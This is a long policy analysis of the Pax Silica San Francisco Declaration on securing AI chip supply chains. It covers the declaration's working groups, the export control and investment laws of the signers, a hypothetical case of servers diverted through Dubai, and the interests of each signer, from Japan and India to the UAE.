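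The group on supply chain cooperation would cover the whole SI "technology stack" and may have the most concrete job of the five. The signers want a joint list of critical technologies and supply chains that need more protection, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) relays the same report but describes the signers as seeking only to "identify" such technologies. The State Department's release, as Times of Oman describes it, refers to a common framework for identifying them, which is closer to Open Magazine's version. Negotiators would have to agree on the contents of a joint list, whereas each government could apply a framework in its own way.

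A shortage alert system would be easier to set up. The Indo-Pacific agreement created a network in which a member facing a sudden disruption can call an emergency meeting. Six of the ten signers helped negotiate that agreement, so they have a model to copy.

The name of the group on safe harbours and supply chain security hubs is the hardest to interpret. In law, a safe harbour is a rule that protects people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. A server maker that had made the agreed checks on a customer might escape punishment if the customer secretly resold the servers. But the phrase could also mean physical places. Bureaucracy Times calls the group's subject "secure industrial hubs", and Radar Digital describes it as secure investment and supply hubs.

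If the group deals with places, it could write common security requirements for ports and industrial zones, such as rules on who may own a terminal or lease a factory site. The planned zone in the Philippines is Pax Silica's first infrastructure project, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. It is unclear whether members that did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, such as the Philippines, could join the group.

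The group could also build on Pax Pass, which the State Department presented in June as a platform for moving valuable AI goods. Like the system planned for Panama, it would process verified cargo faster, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Customs authorities already have a simpler version of this. The United States and Japan, for example, have recognised each other's trusted-trader programmes since 2009.

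The group on SI security and resilience could set minimum security standards for data centres that hold the most capable models, or run joint exercises in which operators respond to a simulated attack. Sharing warnings about real attacks would be more valuable, but much of that information is secret. The United States, Britain and Australia have exchanged intelligence for decades through the Five Eyes alliance, but the other seven signers are not members. Japan introduced security clearances for sensitive economic information only in May 2025. Governments will probably continue to share some warnings in pairs rather than with all ten signers.

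None of the five groups has export controls or investment screening in its name. Helberg had put both at the centre of the founding declaration. Harici, a Turkish news site, quoted him as saying that it "commits us to a process" of aligning export controls and screening foreign investments. The groups on supply chains or security might take them up. Officials may also prefer to discuss them privately, since many such decisions affect a single company.

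### National laws in four signer countries

Customs officers in Japan or India can act only under their own country's law, whatever the groups agree on. The four countries in the table have quite different laws.

| | United States | Japan | India | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main export control laws | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (1949) | Foreign Trade Act (1992) and an act on weapons of mass destruction (2005) | Decree-law on goods subject to non-proliferation (2021) |
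| Reach beyond the border | Follows American goods and many foreign goods made with American technology | Generally ends once the goods have left Japan | Mostly limited to exports and to goods linked to weapons of mass destruction | Covers re-export and transit through the country |
| Foreign investment | Security review of takeovers in any sector and of some minority stakes | Advance notice from 1% of a listed company in sensitive sectors, with exemptions | Approval for investors from neighbouring countries, plus limits in some sectors | Approval in certain strategic sectors, but no general security review |
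| Infrastructure | Separate rules for each sector and much voluntary guidance | Advance review of important equipment at designated operators | Telecoms equipment only from trusted sources, and special status for vital computer systems | National cybersecurity standards for critical operators |

The American export controls have the widest scope. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive most goods under American jurisdiction without a licence, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Japan keeps a list of foreign organisations suspected of links to weapons programmes. A Japanese exporter can sell to a listed organisation without a licence if the goods clearly will not be used for such programmes.

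Japan is stricter about certain products. In July 2023 it added 23 types of chip-making equipment to its export controls. Exporters need an individual licence to send this equipment to most countries, including China, although the rules do not single China out.

India's control list, called SCOMET, largely follows international lists. The government's powers over goods outside the list mainly concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. India has no close equivalent of the Entity List for Chinese technology companies. The UAE's law also grew out of efforts to stop the spread of weapons. Its transit rules are unusually important because so much cargo changes ships or planes in Dubai. BIS has several times added companies based in the UAE to the Entity List, so a strict law may be a poor guide to how often officials inspect cargo.

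The UAE is the most welcoming of the four to foreign investors, because they have been able to own 100% of most companies there since 2021. India's April 2020 rule on investment from neighbouring countries applies mainly to Chinese investors in practice. Japan's 1% threshold for giving notice is much lower than most countries', although many investors are exempt if they stay out of management.

The United States can block or unwind a deal even when the buyer is from an allied country. In January 2025 President Biden blocked Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, from taking over US Steel. President Trump allowed the takeover five months later, on conditions that gave the US government a say in some of US Steel's decisions. A call for stronger enforcement could therefore affect companies from the signing countries as well as Chinese ones.

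Governments often pass infrastructure laws in response to failures. In July 2023, ransomware shut down the computer system that runs container terminals at Nagoya, one of Japan's busiest ports, for more than two days. Japan then gave its government the power to review port operators' important equipment before installation, as it already could in other industries.

India's rules give companies six hours to report a cyber incident, while a 2022 American law gives critical infrastructure operators 72 hours to report a serious one. If the same attack hit data centres in both countries, Indian officials could know about it almost three days before American ones. They would be free to pass on the warning, but the declaration does not require them to.

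### A suspicious shipment in Dubai

According to Free Press Journal, Helberg told the Financial Times that designing, making and shipping a chip can each involve a different country. Smuggling a chip can also involve several countries.

Suppose a company in India buys 50 AI servers with American chips, worth around $15 million, and resells them to a trading firm in Southeast Asia. While the servers are in a Dubai warehouse between flights, BIS receives a tip that the real buyer is a Chinese company on the Entity List.

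The United States has the strongest legal claim, because its export controls still apply to the chips. BIS can warn the airline and the Indian seller that delivery without a licence would be illegal, demand records from the American manufacturer and later add the trading firm to the Entity List. Its export control officers in Dubai and New Delhi check where American goods end up, but they need the host government's consent to inspect anything and cannot seize crates in a foreign airport.

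The UAE can stop the servers because they are on its territory. Its officials can hold controlled goods in transit and investigate false papers. But the buyer's place on an American list does not make the sale a crime under UAE law. If the servers are not on the UAE's own control list and the documents look correct, officials may have little legal basis for holding them. The government might still help because it wants to keep buying American chips.

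The servers have left India, but the company that sold them is still there, so Indian investigators can question it, examine its export declaration and check whether the servers needed an Indian licence. The company may have broken no Indian law if it honestly believed the trading firm was the final customer.

Japan has no role unless the plane stops there. If it does, Japanese customs could inspect the crates, but Japan's controls on cargo in transit mostly cover arms and goods linked to weapons of mass destruction, so Japan would probably have less power than the UAE to hold the servers under export control law.

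The most useful thing cooperation could add is time. A flight connection may last six hours, and a request that passes through an embassy and two ministries can easily take longer. Under the declaration, the signers could agree on the following steps:

1. Each government names an office that answers urgent requests at any hour.
2. The government that suspects diversion sends the servers' serial numbers, the names of the companies and as much of its evidence as it can share.
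3. The transit country holds the cargo for a fixed period, perhaps 72 hours, while the seller proves who the final customer is.
4. If the seller cannot do so, the cargo goes back to where it came from.

Officials could begin the first two steps without new legislation, subject to existing secrecy rules. The hold is harder, because a court in the transit country may require stronger grounds than a foreign government's suspicion. The UAE could solve this by letting officials delay certain servers when the final customer is unverified. The signers would also have to decide who compensates an honest company when a tip is wrong, or shippers might start avoiding the countries that cooperate most.

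A case in Singapore shows what a signer can do under its ordinary laws. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would end up with servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and the transactions involved about $390 million. Singapore's government had said the same month that it was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It could still bring charges because the alleged lies were a crime in Singapore wherever the servers went. But fraud charges usually come after the goods have left, so they are better at deterring smugglers than at stopping a particular shipment.

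### Comparison with the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is also voluntary, but it has developed procedures since it began in 1996. Members meet every year, a small secretariat in Vienna supports them, and technical experts update the control lists. Six of the ten signers are members. Israel and Singapore are not, but they largely follow the lists, so at least eight signers use largely the same technical standards.

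Wassenaar members also tell each other about refused sales. If Japan refuses a licence for an item on the sensitive part of the list, India can still approve an essentially identical sale, but if it does so within three years, it should notify the other members, including Japan, normally within 30 to 60 days. The published accounts of the San Francisco Declaration mention no similar practice.

The Wassenaar Arrangement would give only limited help with the servers in Dubai. The UAE is not a member, and the arrangement's threshold for fast computers counts 64-bit calculations, the precise kind that scientists use in simulations, while AI models mostly run on faster, less precise ones. Wassenaar has never adopted the thresholds the United States uses for AI chips, so even a member that follows the common list exactly can have different rules from Washington on an Nvidia processor.

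Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have found it difficult to agree on new controls, partly because the group, which includes Russia, decides by consensus. The Pax Silica signers could set an AI chip threshold without Russia's consent. They would still have to agree among themselves, and Israel, India and the Gulf states may not want the same threshold.

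### Is informal coordination enough?

Recent experience with export controls on chip-making equipment suggests that informal coordination can work quickly. After the United States restricted exports to China in October 2022, it persuaded Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023 to introduce controls of their own. The three governments did not publish an agreement. Japan's rules took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September, less than a year after the American rules and almost certainly sooner than they would have under a treaty.

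Governments can also reward partners that adopt equivalent export controls. In September 2024 BIS introduced controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip-making equipment, and let exporters ship these goods without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The United States could make the same offer to Pax Silica members, which would give them a commercial reason to tighten their rules.

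Smaller groups of governments can act when it is impractical for all ten to act together. In June 2026, for example, the Japanese and British prime ministers issued a bilateral declaration on economic security, together with a partnership on frontier technology, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-UK Joint Declaration on Economic Security Cooperation* (2026). ORF America acknowledges criticism that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but considers it the best-placed grouping for this work.

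Radar Digital points out that any specific measures depend on later decisions by the signers. If the commitments rely on goodwill, no signer has to act when acting is expensive. If one signer refuses a large order from China, its companies lose the money at once and a competitor in another signer country may take the order, so each government has a reason to wait for the others.

The chip equipment example is also weaker than it looks because three countries made nearly all the machines that mattered, and the United States could threaten to extend its own controls if the other two refused. Even so, Chinese chipmakers bought large amounts of Japanese and Dutch equipment before the new rules took effect. Servers are much harder to control because they can pass through almost any airport. One country that does not check them can undo the checks of several others, so the lack of obligation matters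 more for servers than for chipmaking equipment.

The ten signers could reduce the problem by adopting notices like Wassenaar's. Each government would tell the others when it refuses a sale of AI servers, and would explain itself if it approves a sale that another has refused. This would not require a treaty or a common list of banned buyers, although some signers would first have to relax the confidentiality rules that protect companies' licence applications.

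## Who signed, who did not, and what the signers in Asia, Australia and Britain want

Any notices about refused sales would at first reach only the ten governments that signed. Pax Silica had 25 members by August 2026, and some of the 15 that did not sign are home to companies essential to the AI supply chain.

### The first ten members

The ten signers were also the first ten governments to sign Pax Silica's founding declaration: the seven that ITIF names as founders, then Qatar, the UAE and India. Sweden, the eleventh to sign the founding declaration, did not sign the San Francisco Declaration.

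This pattern explains the name "Founders Retreat", if "founders" includes three governments that joined within ten weeks. It also explains why Qatar, which makes no chips, signed before the Netherlands. There may have been a practical reason too, since ten governments can agree on a text faster than 25.

The declaration is apparently open to at least some later signers. Open Magazine reported that Helberg told the Financial Times he expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. As of early December, there was no public report that any of them had. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still referred to the United States and nine other signers. It is unclear whether the remaining Pax Silica members, such as Finland, Norway, the Philippines and Kazakhstan, have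 been invited to sign.

The Europeans may simply have needed more time, but some EU states worry that Washington's proposed rules are too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. France had made a harsher complaint in June, calling Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). The Commission replied that the founding declaration was not legally binding. It could say the same about the San Francisco text, although a call for stronger enforcement is harder to dismiss as a statement of general principles.

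A signature from the Commission would have little effect by itself. The EU has a common list of controlled goods, but national governments decide on export licences. For chip-making equipment, the Dutch and German signatures would matter more.

### What the ten do not cover

CEPA complained in an early analysis that three core manufacturing powers, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany, were missing from Pax Silica. The Netherlands and Germany have since joined Pax Silica, but none of the three signed the San Francisco Declaration.

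The most obvious gap is lithography. ASML assembles its extreme ultraviolet machines in the Netherlands, with mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the Dutch government already controls exports of advanced lithography machines. ASML also develops the machines' light source in San Diego, which gives the United States some authority over them.

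In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control over key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars and electronics. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China, and carmakers in several countries ran short. The Dutch government suspended its order that November. After that dispute, it may well want to consider the words "hostile control" carefully before signing the declaration.

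Taiwan's absence matters more, because TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. None of the ten signers has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and signing beside its government days before the Trump–Xi meeting would have angered Beijing. ORF America still counts Taiwan as part of the Pax Silica grouping. Taiwan can also act without signing. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, two of China's most important chip companies, to its own list of buyers that need an export licence.

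The Philippines matters more for infrastructure than for technology. It mines nickel and packages chips, and Pax Silica's largest planned industrial site is there. Protests against the site, which drew tens of thousands of people according to Maxwell, made 15 November an awkward day to sign a second text. But no later member signed either, so the country's absence can be explained without the protests.

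Canada and Mexico are not members of Pax Silica, and ORF America lists their absence among the criticisms of the initiative. Mexico's absence matters because its factories assemble many of the servers that American data centres use.

### How much the six depend on China

Six of the signers are in Asia, Australia and Britain. They trade with China in different ways, so the table uses a different measure where one fits better.

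| Signer | Main contributions to the AI supply chain | Trade with China |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Chip-making chemicals, wafers and equipment | About 17% of goods exports (2025) |
| South Korea | Memory chips | About 18% of goods exports (2025) |
| Australia | Rare earths, lithium and other minerals | About a third of goods exports (2024) |
| India | Chip designers, new packaging plants and a large market | Goods trade deficit of about $99 billion (year to March 2025) |
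| Singapore | Chip plants, equipment factories and a major port | About 13% of goods trade (2024) |
| United Kingdom | Processor designs and AI research | Between 5% and 6% of all trade (year to March 2025) |

Export shares show what a country would lose if China stopped buying its goods, but they are a poor guide to the harm from losing Chinese supplies. Losing a few tonnes of dysprosium can hurt a factory more than losing a large volume of ordinary trade. Britain buys most of its rare earth magnets from China, directly or inside finished products, although it looks safe in the table.

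Early coverage of the signing quotes Helberg and the State Department at length but barely quotes most of the other governments. South Korea is the main exception. The aims of the other five are clearer from their earlier policies.

### Japan: the country that has already been cut off

Japanese companies make around 90% of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lets a lithography machine print a pattern, and about half of its silicon wafers. A chip plant cannot easily replace either, because changing a chemical supplier can take months of testing.

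In 2010, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months after the Japanese coast guard arrested a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands. Japan got about 90% of its rare earths from China at the time. It responded by building stockpiles, designing motors that need less of the metals, and lending money to Lynas, an Australian mining company. China's share has since fallen to roughly 60–70%. This is the best evidence that diversification works, but the change took more than a decade, and China is still Japan's main supplier.

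A new dispute began in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped importing Japanese seafood. In January 2026 it banned sales of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japan's armed forces, and to anyone else who might use them to strengthen Japan's military. The declaration's clause on economic coercion therefore describes something that had happened to Japan earlier that year, but it contains no promise to help Japan if China does this again.

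Japanese equipment makers have the most to lose from stricter enforcement. Tokyo Electron, the largest of them, has recently made a third or more of its sales in China. If Japan tightens its controls and the Netherlands does not, some of those orders could go to Dutch companies, so Japan has a commercial reason to want the Dutch to sign.

### South Korea: memory chips made in China

Second Vice Foreign Minister Kim Jina signed for South Korea. At the retreat, she also joined talks between governments and companies, and she met Helberg separately the next day, according to The Korea Herald's *Senior S. Korean, US diplomats discuss AI cooperation, strategic investment* (2026). The ministry's account of that meeting is mostly about business. Kim presented South Korea as capable across the AI value chain and outlined projects in semiconductors, data centres and "physical AI" (AI that controls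 robots and other machines). Both sides agreed to encourage their companies to work together.

Kim also asked for American support for investment projects that South Korea had announced in October, and for stable conditions for Korean businesspeople who travel to the United States. The second request goes back to September 2025, when US immigration officers detained more than 300 South Korean workers at a battery plant under construction in Georgia. The detentions caused anger in South Korea, where many people asked why their companies should invest in a country that arrests the engineers they send.

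South Korea had used the June summit in a similar way. Free Press Journal's *Pax Silica Summit* reports that Kim called there for stronger cooperation on AI and semiconductor supply chains and explained her government's chip strategy. Neither account mentions that South Korea's two big chipmakers have some of their largest factories in China, which is the hardest problem for the country.

Samsung makes more than a third of its flash memory, which stores data, in Xi'an, China. SK Hynix makes around 40% of its DRAM, a computer's working memory, in Wuxi, and has a flash memory plant in Dalian. These plants need American equipment and spare parts. When the United States restricted exports of chip equipment to China in 2022, it exempted the plants, at first for a year and later indefinitely.

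In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the open-ended permission on 31 December. It said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing plants, but not what they needed to expand them or upgrade their technology. The companies then received approval for all of 2026. A yearly approval lets the factories run but makes long-term investment risky, because a memory plant needs new equipment every few years to stay competitive.

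The San Francisco definitions do not resolve this. They count both manufacturing capability and knowledge as sensitive, and the Korean plants have both in China. In 2023 South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with stealing factory plans to build a copy about 1.5 kilometres from the Xi'an plant. He denied the charges. A strict reading of the declaration would favour moving production out of China.

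But closing the plants could also harm the signers, because the world would lose a large part of its memory supply for several years and China's own memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, would gain customers. South Korea would benefit from slow change, with permission to keep the old plants running while the newest production stays at home. It has more influence over the rules inside a working group than outside one, which is probably a better reason to sign than anything in the text.

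### Australia: a supplier that needs customers

Australia supplies more than a third of the world's mined lithium, and Lynas is the largest producer of separated rare earths outside China. In May 2025 its refinery in Malaysia began producing dysprosium, one of the heavy rare earths that China had restricted a month earlier. In October 2025 Australia and the United States agreed to invest at least $1 billion each in mineral projects within six months. One is a plant in Western Australia that could supply about 10% of the world's gallium.

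Australia has also been a target of economic pressure. After the Australian government called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal, lobster and other goods worth about A$20 billion a year. Most exporters found other buyers, and China had lifted nearly all the restrictions by the end of 2024. It never restricted iron ore, Australia's largest export, because Chinese steel mills needed it. The episode gives Australians a reason to support the clause on coercion, but also a reason to doubt that they need the clause.

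Australia mostly wants Pax Silica to bring it buyers who will pay more than the Chinese price. Its government has budgeted A$1.2 billion for a strategic reserve of critical minerals, but a reserve cannot replace factories that buy the metal every month. Japan, South Korea and the United States have such factories, so the signers include both buyers and sellers. The main worry in Australia is that the country will mine the ore and be left with the refining waste, which can be radioactive, while the profitable manufacturing happens elsewhere.

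### India: from exclusion to "aligned partners"

India has about a fifth of the world's chip design engineers, though most work for foreign companies. The government began a $10 billion subsidy programme for chip and display factories in 2021. Many of the resulting projects are packaging plants, which are easier to build than plants that make chips.

India's dependence on Chinese supplies became obvious in 2025. When China introduced licences for rare earth exports, the carmaker Maruti Suzuki cut its early production target for its first electric car by about two-thirds. India has some of the largest rare earth reserves in the world but makes almost no magnets. In November 2025 its cabinet approved about $800 million in subsidies for magnet factories that could produce 6,000 tonnes a year.

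The founding summit took place the following month without India. Jairam Ramesh, a senior figure in the opposition Congress party, said membership would have benefited India and linked its exclusion to the decline in relations between Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The United States had raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50% in August 2025, and half of that was a penalty for buying Russian oil.

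The timing of India's entry supports Ramesh's explanation over a less political one, that India did not control any stage of the supply chain. CEPA notes that most of the founding group qualified because they host "major AI chokepoints", such as Japan's chemicals and Australia's minerals. India had no equivalent, but it still had none when it joined ten weeks later. By then, its relationship with the United States had changed. In January 2026 the new American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced that India would receive an invitation, and in early February the two governments reached a trade deal that lowered the tariffs.

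India's membership in Pax Silica revived a debate about strategic autonomy, the principle that India should work with every major power without joining any camp. India helped found the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961 and belongs to BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia. It buys Russian weapons and oil, and had spent more than a year repairing relations with China after a deadly border clash in 2020. The case against Pax Silica is that it draws India into an American campaign just as the government is trying to calm its border with China, and that a president who raised tariffs to 50% could do so again.

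Supporters can reply that India needs technology to be autonomous. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped India's purchases of advanced AI chips while exempting 18 close allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took full effect, but the episode showed that a decision in Washington could limit India's access to chips. Depending on China for magnets leaves India with little more autonomy. On this view, having several suppliers gives India more freedom, and a non-binding text does little to constrain it.

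That argument is harder to defend for the November text than for the founding declaration, because the signers call themselves "aligned partners" in the passage quoted by Times of Oman, an unusual phrase for India to sign. Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) places the signing amid "growing US-China rivalry" but does not suggest that the government accepted an obligation to take part in that rivalry.

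Russia could cause more trouble than China. India could sign without calling Russia a hostile actor, but its disagreement with Washington over Russia could still matter in practice. In 2024, an Indian drug company reportedly shipped Russia about $300 million of servers containing Nvidia's AI chips, which Indian law did not clearly prohibit. If Washington reported a similar shipment under the new declaration, India would have to decide whether "stronger enforcement" of its own policies included stopping it.

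### Singapore: a trading hub under suspicion

Singapore makes about one in ten of the world's chips and around a fifth of its chip-making equipment. Most of the chips are older or more specialised than the ones that train AI models, but data centres need them too. Singapore also has the world's second-busiest container port, so the infrastructure clauses apply to it more directly than to most signers.

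Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, the American grouping, but has only been invited to join WAICO, the Chinese one. Its governments have long said that they act in Singapore's own interests rather than choose between the United States and China. The San Francisco Declaration fits that position if Singapore treats it as a text about reliable trade, but fits less well if the other signers expect Singapore to enforce American restrictions.

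The BIS rule of 16 November shows why they might. In its 2025 financial year Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for about 18% of its revenue, while less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped there. The difference mostly reflects how multinational companies pay their bills, though it can look suspicious. Nvidia has said that nearly all the controlled data-centre hardware billed through Singapore was for American customers. Some smuggling can still go unnoticed among so many transactions. Singapore's economy depends on companies trusting it as a place to trade through, so it needs a reputation for checking those transactions, and signing the declaration is an easy way to show that it is willing to do so.

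### The United Kingdom: small exposure, few factories

Britain's best-known contribution is Arm, a Cambridge company whose processor designs are in nearly every smartphone and many data-centre chips. Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories, is in London. The Japanese investor SoftBank owns most of Arm, and the American company Google owns DeepMind. Britain has few chip plants and no large one for advanced chips.

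Britain has already applied something like the declaration's tests at home. In November 2022 the government ordered Nexperia, which later caused the Dutch dispute, to sell most of its stake in Britain's largest chip plant, at Newport in Wales. The government's reasons included the risk that technology and knowledge from the site could harm national security. The plant made fairly ordinary chips, and it counted as sensitive partly because of who owned it. Vishay, an American company, bought it in 2024.

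The British government has also set numerical targets for dependence, which the San Francisco text does not. Its critical minerals strategy of November 2025 says that by 2035 no single country should supply more than 60% of any critical mineral Britain uses. It also aims to meet 10% of demand from domestic production and 20% from recycling. The working group on supply chains could use the 60% limit to define "excessive dependencies", though Japan's rare earth supply might exceed it even after 15 years of effort.

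The objections in Britain concern the United States as much as China. Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement in September 2025, but in December the Trump administration suspended work on it because of disputes over British food standards and a tax on large technology companies. Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited Beijing the following month to improve trade. British critics of relying on American technology can cite the suspension as evidence that an "aligned partner" may also use access as leverage, and the declaration's clause on economic coercion does not exempt partners.

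## Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in the declaration

Three of the ten signers are in the Middle East. Israel contributes chip designers and cybersecurity companies, Qatar has gas and capital, and the United Arab Emirates has capital, energy and one of the largest data centre projects outside the United States. Their signatures are probably the most surprising of the ten, because Israel and Qatar have no diplomatic relations and Israel had bombed Doha fourteen months earlier.

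### Israel: chip design and Fort Foundry One

Israel designs far more chips than it makes. Nvidia's largest development centre outside the United States is there, with about 5,000 employees. The centre grew out of Mellanox, an Israeli company that Nvidia bought in 2020 for about $7 billion, and it designs much of the networking equipment that lets thousands of processors work on one AI model. Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company owned by Amazon, designs Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Israel also has many cybersecurity companies, including Wiz, which Google agreed to buy in 2025 for $32 billion.

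Israel is weaker in manufacturing. Intel has a large plant at Kiryat Gat but halted a planned $25 billion expansion in 2024. Pax Silica's main project in Israel, Fort Foundry One, could fill part of the gap. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) describes it as a flagship semiconductor facility on a 99-year lease that draws on the work of a dozen nations. The article does not name those nations or the leaseholder, and it gives no cost, capacity or opening date. Who holds the lease could matter a great deal, because a much vaguer plan for American rules at the Philippine hub caused a public dispute.

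Fort Foundry One is presumably the US–Israel industrial park that EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, lists among Pax Silica's first projects. The newsletter also mentions talks on the India–Middle East–Europe Corridor, a planned trade route that would run by sea from India to the UAE, by rail across Saudi Arabia and Jordan to the Israeli port of Haifa, and by sea to Europe. Saudi Arabia and Jordan are not members of Pax Silica, so its members could not build the middle of the route alone.

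Israel needs minerals and customers in return. Its ambassador to the Philippines, Dana Kursh, has suggested that Philippine nickel could complement Israeli skill in AI and chip design. Israel also has reason to want a secure place among America's partners, because a Biden administration rule, since withdrawn, would have capped its chip purchases, along with those of India, Qatar and the UAE.

### Qatar: gas, helium and a sovereign wealth fund

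Before the war with Iran, Qatar supplied about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and nearly a third of the world's helium, which Qatari plants separate from the same gas. The gas can also generate cheap electricity for data centres. The Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, manages more than $500 billion and has invested in the AI company Anthropic. In December 2025 the fund's new AI company, Qai, announced a $20 billion venture with Brookfield, a Canadian investor, to build data centres in Qatar and abroad.

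Qatar probably signed as much for security as for chips. It hosts Al Udeid, the largest American base in the Middle East. Iran fired missiles at the base in June 2025, and Israel bombed Doha that September. President Trump then signed an order stating that the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own peace and security. A small country attacked by two opposing powers within three months has good reason to seek more ties to Washington, even non-binding ones.

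### The UAE: a five-gigawatt campus

Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed attended the unveiling of the UAE's largest AI project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The project would have 5 gigawatts of capacity, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The full campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country currently does, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The UAE's four nuclear reactors produce roughly that amount.

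G42 leads the project. It is an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser. The project's first phase, Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion, and its partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

The first 200 megawatts may be running late. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of the state investor Mubadala, promised them for the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). Less than three weeks before that quarter ended, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), still said only that they were due that year. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives a figure of 500 megawatts in 2026. The lower figure is more credible because it matches what Al Mubarak told investors while construction was under way.

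The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than twice its annual economic output, and wants access to technology in exchange. When the UAE joined Pax Silica in January, its minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, said membership would speed up American security reviews of Emirati investments and give the country "seats on the table", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). The founding declaration does not provide for faster reviews, so he was describing what he expected from Washington.

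The National's report on the San Francisco signing emphasised protection more than access. Combs presented the declaration on 16 November as a way to safeguard sensitive AI technology and combat its "unauthorised transfer or misuse". This emphasis suits the UAE government, which has spent several years persuading Washington to trust it with American chips. Two days later, the Abu Dhabi newspaper Al-Ittihad (الاتحاد) put more weight on practical cooperation. Its report, *عمران شرف يشارك في ملتقى «باكس سيليكا» في سان فرانسيسكو* (2026), said that Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, had taken part in the retreat. He may have signed for the UAE, but the newspaper's summary mentions only his attendance.

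### How Washington licenses chips to the Gulf

Since 2023, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to the Gulf states, mainly because US officials feared that China would obtain the chips or use them remotely. The US Bureau of Industry and Security exempts a group of countries, including Israel, from this requirement.

The Trump administration has loosened the policy in stages. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, 35,000 processors would use about 70 megawatts, or about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch had arrived.

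In July BIS went further and let some buyers in the UAE receive the chips without a licence. The table summarises the terms in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Buyer in the UAE | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
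| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and other buyers | Licence needed unless BIS approves the buyer |

An exporter can skip the licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. G42 and Core42 must also become US companies by April 2027 or reapply to keep their status. BIS does not explain how a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser would become a US company.

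The same rule moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. The embassy presents this as recognition that the UAE is among America's most trusted technology partners. But BIS does not require a licence to ship AI chips to most other countries in the group, and the UAE does not fully share this benefit. BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, though a single application can cover thousands of chips.

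Pax Silica seems to have had little to do with the July rule easing US export controls for the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cites the country's status as a major defence partner and its support in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war on Iran. The rule refers to the May 2025 AI agreement between the US and the UAE but not to Pax Silica. Qatar had joined Pax Silica two days before the UAE, but the rule did not ease controls for Qatar.

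### Safeguards against diversion to China

In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, the Straits Times reports. The American licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applies to chips delivered in the UAE, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Approved buyers must follow the other American rules on prohibited users and uses, and an officer from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) works with local authorities in the UAE to look for smuggling.

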